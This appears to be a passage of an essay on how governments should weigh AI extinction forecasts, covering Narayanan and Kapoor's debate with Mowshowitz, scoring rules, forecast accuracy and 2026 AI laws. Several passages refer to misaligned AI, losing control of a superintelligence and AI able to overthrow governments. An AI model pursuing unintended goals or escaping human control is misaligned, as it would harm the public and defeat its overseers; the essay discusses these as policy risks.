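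Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". This is wrong for large exaggerations. A forecaster who habitually says 1% when the true probability is one in a million would almost certainly fail the test after 299 questions. Small exaggerations are harder to detect. When G says 1%, the true probability averages 0.5%, and an evaluator would need roughly 3,000 such forecasts to detect the error reliably.

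None of this shows that forecasting skill carries over to predicting AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that forecast. Similarly, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on floods, coups and bank failures but wrong about AI by a factor of a thousand, because the mistake comes from a false belief about AI rather than a habit of exaggerating. The tournament's results fit this possibility. The AI experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes, but the experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. If the experts are wrong about AI, testing them on other rare events probably wouldn't reveal it.

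### Mean or median

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. They argue that forecasters who are unsure should report the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for a 0% forecast that turns out wrong. They explain more precisely in a footnote that proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, while the median may be closer to what we would ordinarily call their true belief.

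Suppose a forecaster considers three probabilities of extinction equally likely: 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 3.4%, a gap like the one in Bates's chain of uncertain steps.

The infinite penalty doesn't cause this. Except at zero, the logarithmic rule penalizes exaggeration more on average than understatement of the same proportion. If the true probability q is small and a forecaster reports k times q, the error adds about q(k − 1 − ln k) to the expected loss. An estimate ten times too high adds about 6.7q, and one ten times too low adds about 1.4q. The rule gives no reward for going above the mean, but the penalty for an understatement comes all at once, when the rare event happens, so a forecaster who dreads a disastrous score might still aim high.

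The mean is usually the right figure for making a decision. If there were 30,000 planets like ours, 10,000 for each of the three probabilities, we would expect AI to cause extinction on one planet in the first group, ten in the second and 1,000 in the third. That is 1,011 planets, or 3.4%. A government that planned around the median of 0.1% would expect only 30, so it would be wrong to use the median to compare the cost of a precaution with the lives it might save. Reporting the mean produces higher numbers, but it is therefore not a bias like favouring incumbents in elections.

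But the mean depends almost entirely on the 10% value. If the forecaster gives that value a one-in-ten chance instead of one in three, and splits the rest evenly, the mean drops to about 1%. If the highest value is 1% instead of 10%, the mean is 0.37%. The median is 0.1% in every case. The mean is the number needed for a decision, but it depends more than the median on a guess about the worst case, which is the hardest guess to justify to a sceptical public.

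Scoring rules probably did not inflate the tournament's medians, because participants earned nothing for the accuracy of their own long-run beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may not respond to the incentives scoring rules create at all.

### Who has to prove what

Mowshowitz says the essay invokes Pascal's wager where it doesn't belong, but he doesn't explain why. One reason might be that the wager concerns tiny probabilities, while even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260, and people buy insurance against less likely events. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the comparison only to people who count everyone who might ever be born, and they separately discuss the expected deaths of people now alive. But both discussions are under a heading that warns against Pascal's wager, so his broader reading is understandable.

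Mowshowitz then writes that the traditional next step is to treat the risk as effectively 0%, which doesn't follow. Narayanan and Kapoor never say that the risk is zero, and they explicitly say that governments should do something. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought the essay far better than most writing on the subject, made a subtler complaint, that it implicitly treated an unknowable p(doom) as evidence of a very low one. He asked why the essay recommended policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, rather than policies that are helpful even if the risk is high.

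Byrnes is right that rejecting a policy because it fails this test amounts to treating the risk as zero. Suppose a licensing rule for large AI models costs $2 billion a year and prevents $1 billion of ordinary fraud and accidents. The rule fails the test because it loses money if there is no extinction risk. It would fail even if the risk were 20% and the rule would halve it. A test based only on the high-risk case would be just as one-sided, since very expensive measures would pass as long as they worked. If governments required policies to pass both tests, they could adopt only the few that almost nobody opposes.

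In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but, like Hickman, questioned the claim that restrictions would increase x-risk. He argued that uncertainty can count both for and against restrictions, and said he was unsure whether governments should restrict AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have answered Mowshowitz by name, though a footnote in their original essay addresses part of what he and the others objected to. In it, they argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict freedom. Because these people use high estimates to justify the restrictions, they must defend their numbers against the charge of upward bias. If anyone proposed restrictions because of low estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would want to examine possible downward biases just as closely.

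This explains why the essay lists only reasons the estimates might be too high, which Byrnes also complained about. But a lack of evidence for the estimates doesn't make them any more likely to be too high.

People can also reasonably disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, even though this restricts their freedom, because a dangerous one would harm patients. Someone who thinks AI developers are imposing a risk on everyone else will want a similar rule for them. Governments can also act on a low estimate without restricting anyone. In the same issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz criticised an op-ed in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for American investment in AI infrastructure and didn't mention extinction. A government that followed this advice would be assuming that the risk was low enough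 to accept, but under the footnote, nobody would have to defend that assumption.

Mowshowitz's argument for regulation that week didn't depend on a p(doom) figure. The AI company Anthropic had proposed changes to SB 1047 that would remove the state's power to act before a catastrophe happened. Mowshowitz wanted the state to have that power, arguing that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and that nobody would be left to pay if a catastrophe killed everyone. His argument assumes that a catastrophe is likely enough to be worth preventing, but the gap in liability law is the same whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

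## 2025 and 2026: the authors' later answers and the record of AI forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have argued with Mowshowitz directly since August 2024, but they have addressed the question behind his reply, which is how a government should act if it can't rely on a probability. Their fullest answer is in the last part of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025.

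Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. They also expect people to stay in control of AI. They say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. This leaves out a lot that matters for policy, because a government also has to decide how much to spend on preventing outcomes far worse than the median.

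### Acting without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their objection that nobody has a sound probability to put into an expected-value calculation, and they add that the calculation's other inputs are also unreliable. Nobody knows how much good or harm each policy would do, and a measure meant to reduce the danger might increase it. People disagree about how much worse extinction is than other catastrophes. There is also no obvious way to quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom on grounds they can reasonably reject.

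Their main example of a policy that could backfire is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or companies have powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open models. In July 2024 they promised to explain why restrictions would increase x-risk. Here they argue that if a few companies supply all the powerful models, a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for safety work. Governments might also neglect other defences and be unprepared if someone leaked a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce the limits for long, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

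These arguments are reasonable for misuse and accidents but weaker for losing control of a superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that nonproliferation might help to contain one. Whether nonproliferation raises or lowers the total risk therefore depends partly on how likely a superintelligence is, and they say nobody can provide that probability.

They don't think compromise would work either. Defending against a superintelligence requires central control over AI, while defending against people who misuse AI often requires making it more widely available. A government that did half of each could end up poorly protected against both.

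Narayanan and Kapoor instead favor robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong. They also want governments to treat better evidence as a goal in itself, for example by funding research on how criminals actually use AI. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means acting now so that society can absorb harms nobody can predict.

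Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for software developers who use AI to defend against cyberattacks. They call the measures in these three groups "no regret" policies because they expect them to help whatever happens with AI. The fourth group includes promoting competition and open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. They acknowledge that this group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend that governments pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

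By their own definition, measures in the last group aren't robust, since they could do great harm if AI doesn't stay normal. A government might also change course too late, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Choosing such a measure requires at least a rough probability that AI won't stay normal. Suppose open models bring a benefit of 1 if AI stays normal and a loss of 99 if a superintelligence appears. Promoting them is then worthwhile only if the chance of a superintelligence is below 1%. A government that promotes open models assumes the chance is below some such limit, even if it never states one.

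People who take superintelligence seriously can also favour robust policies. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a paper in which the research organisation RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Some of RAND's proposals, such as better AI literacy, are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Others, such as technology to verify future AI agreements and emergency plans for officials, are meant for a world that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely.

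### Speculative risks

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with a forecast of nuclear war, which depends on future events and is unlikely to be settled by more observation. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. In their view, catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. It depends on assumptions they find dubious, including that people would give an AI great power before it had behaved sensibly in less important work.

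Scott Alexander and his colleagues reject this approach in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They object to putting speculative risks in a separate, lower-priority class, and to not preparing for risks that aren't immediate enough. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting models to be able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't. If they are right, a government that waits for research to settle the question might have no time left to prepare.

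The asteroid example helps Alexander's side more than Narayanan and Kapoor's. A speculative risk can be large. If there is a 50% chance that the true risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 20%, the overall risk is 10%. Astronomers also had about seven years before the possible impact, and observing the asteroid didn't make it more dangerous, whereas AI researchers learn much of what a more powerful system will do by building one. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to respond to speculative risks by funding research that would reduce the uncertainty, but the two sides disagree about what else governments should do in the meantime.

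In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and published a guide to the essay. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because he saw the main disagreements differently and they expected the two sides to talk past each other. They wrote that policymakers will have to react quickly to surprises instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Their example was Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Alexander's co-authors, who in 2021 predicted what AI would be like in 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its effects on society were mostly wrong.

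Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into measuring present-day AI. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns people when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They also admitted that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, not slightly wrong. That is a good reason for a government to hedge, because every policy that depends on their view would fail at the same time.

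### When the exact number matters

An invented example can show when a government needs an exact estimate. Let p be the probability of extinction, r the share of that risk a policy would remove, L the loss if extinction happens and C the policy's cost. The policy is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose L is 1,000,000 units. The second column shows how high p must be for a policy that removes 10% of the risk to be worthwhile. In the third column, the policy has a 60% chance of removing 10% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 10%, so on average it removes only 2%.

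| Cost of the policy | Minimum p if r is 10% | Minimum p if r averages 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 20% | 100% |

The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. If r is 10%, both groups should support the policy that costs 100 and oppose the one that costs 20,000, and should disagree only about the one that costs 1,000. This supports Mowshowitz's view that a rough number is often good enough. But his grouping of everyone between 10% and 90% is too rough for the most expensive policy, which is worthwhile at 80% but not at 12%.

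The third column supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. With a 40% chance of backfiring, the policy that costs 1,000 isn't worth its cost even at the experts' 3%, and the most expensive policy would break even only if extinction were certain. If the chances of helping and backfiring were equal, r would average zero and no value of p could justify any cost. People who want restrictions therefore have to defend their estimate of r as carefully as their p(doom).

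But r may be easier to study than p. A government considering a licensing rule can find out which developers the rule would cover and how long others take to build similar models. C is also partly measurable, and it can be negative. If incident reporting prevents enough ordinary accidents to justify its cost, it is worthwhile even when p is zero, provided it doesn't increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret".

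L is harder to agree on. Someone who counts future generations might set it a thousand times higher, which would divide every threshold by a thousand. In the second column, even the policy that costs 20,000 would then pass once p reached 0.02%, far below the superforecasters' median, so the two groups' disagreement about p would not affect whether any of the three policies passed.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

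By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants gave in 2022 to the results that later occurred. The AI questions covered three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Actual result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
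|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But all four depend on how fast AI improves in general, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

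The experts did worse than the superforecasters on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended current trends.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their estimates of existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor had said they would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, but these results give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimates or the experts' higher ones. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, so they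 may hide a difference in how well people understand AI.

Newer forecasts also tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had forecast more progress than most people, expected AI to score 32% on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

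Some forecasters did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, one survey's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

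Todd also notes that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly through the economy even when the technology improves quickly. They had said in advance that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against their view. Fast progress on tests therefore doesn't refute them, but such tests also can't do much to confirm their claims about safety.

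A record of forecasts about AI milestones can improve one part of an extinction estimate. Carlsmith, for example, gave a 65% chance that advanced, goal-directed AI would become feasible and affordable by 2070, and a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. If recent progress made the first step certain and he changed nothing else, his 5% would rise only to about 7.7%. Faster progress could also raise his estimates for the later steps by leaving less time for safety work, but a mathematics score doesn't show by how much.

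Milestones are even less likely to persuade sceptics. Hadshar describes how the institute's concerned and sceptical groups, who put the risk at 20% and 0.12%, looked for the questions due to be answered by 2030 that would change their minds most. The effect of any one answer has a mathematical limit. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives a milestone a 5% chance of happening. Even if AI could cause a catastrophe only after reaching that milestone, seeing it happen should raise the sceptic's estimate to at most 0.12% ÷ 5%, or 2.4%. One such surprise wouldn't close the gap with the concerned group, though a series of them might.

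### Policy at the end of 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but California later passed a milder law, SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require similar frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will go further and become the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

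Developers will have these duties whatever anyone thinks the probability of extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor also list disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection as "no regret" measures, so people can support the laws without settling the argument about p(doom).

The main proposals in Congress would need a stronger justification. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would let the federal government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials with these powers would have to judge how likely a model is to cause great harm. They could base part of that judgement on tests of the model, which isn't possible with a forecast of extinction by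 2100.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to some of these powers. In May 2026, they responded in *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They describe an intervention as more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, puts the burden on people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Requiring approval before release would do the first two, but not the third if Congress passed the requirement. They consider voluntary testing before release much milder and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on AI chips modest.

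In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI creates risks of misuse, but argue that nonproliferation would work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and AI has no equivalent. They think rival countries can match the leading models within months. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later have to resort to harsher and less effective measures.

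People still use extinction probabilities in public argument. In September 2026, The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reported that a safety lead at Anthropic had confirmed that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, with a risk above 10%. A few weeks later, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). In the invented example, a 50% risk would justify even the policy costing 20,000, provided it removed 10% of the risk.

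*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 list of their most important essays, still includes the July 2024 essay among the foundational ones. Mowshowitz has become more worried about how little time may be left. On 19 November 2026, he wrote in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that if trends continue and nobody slows down, AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, though it also might not.
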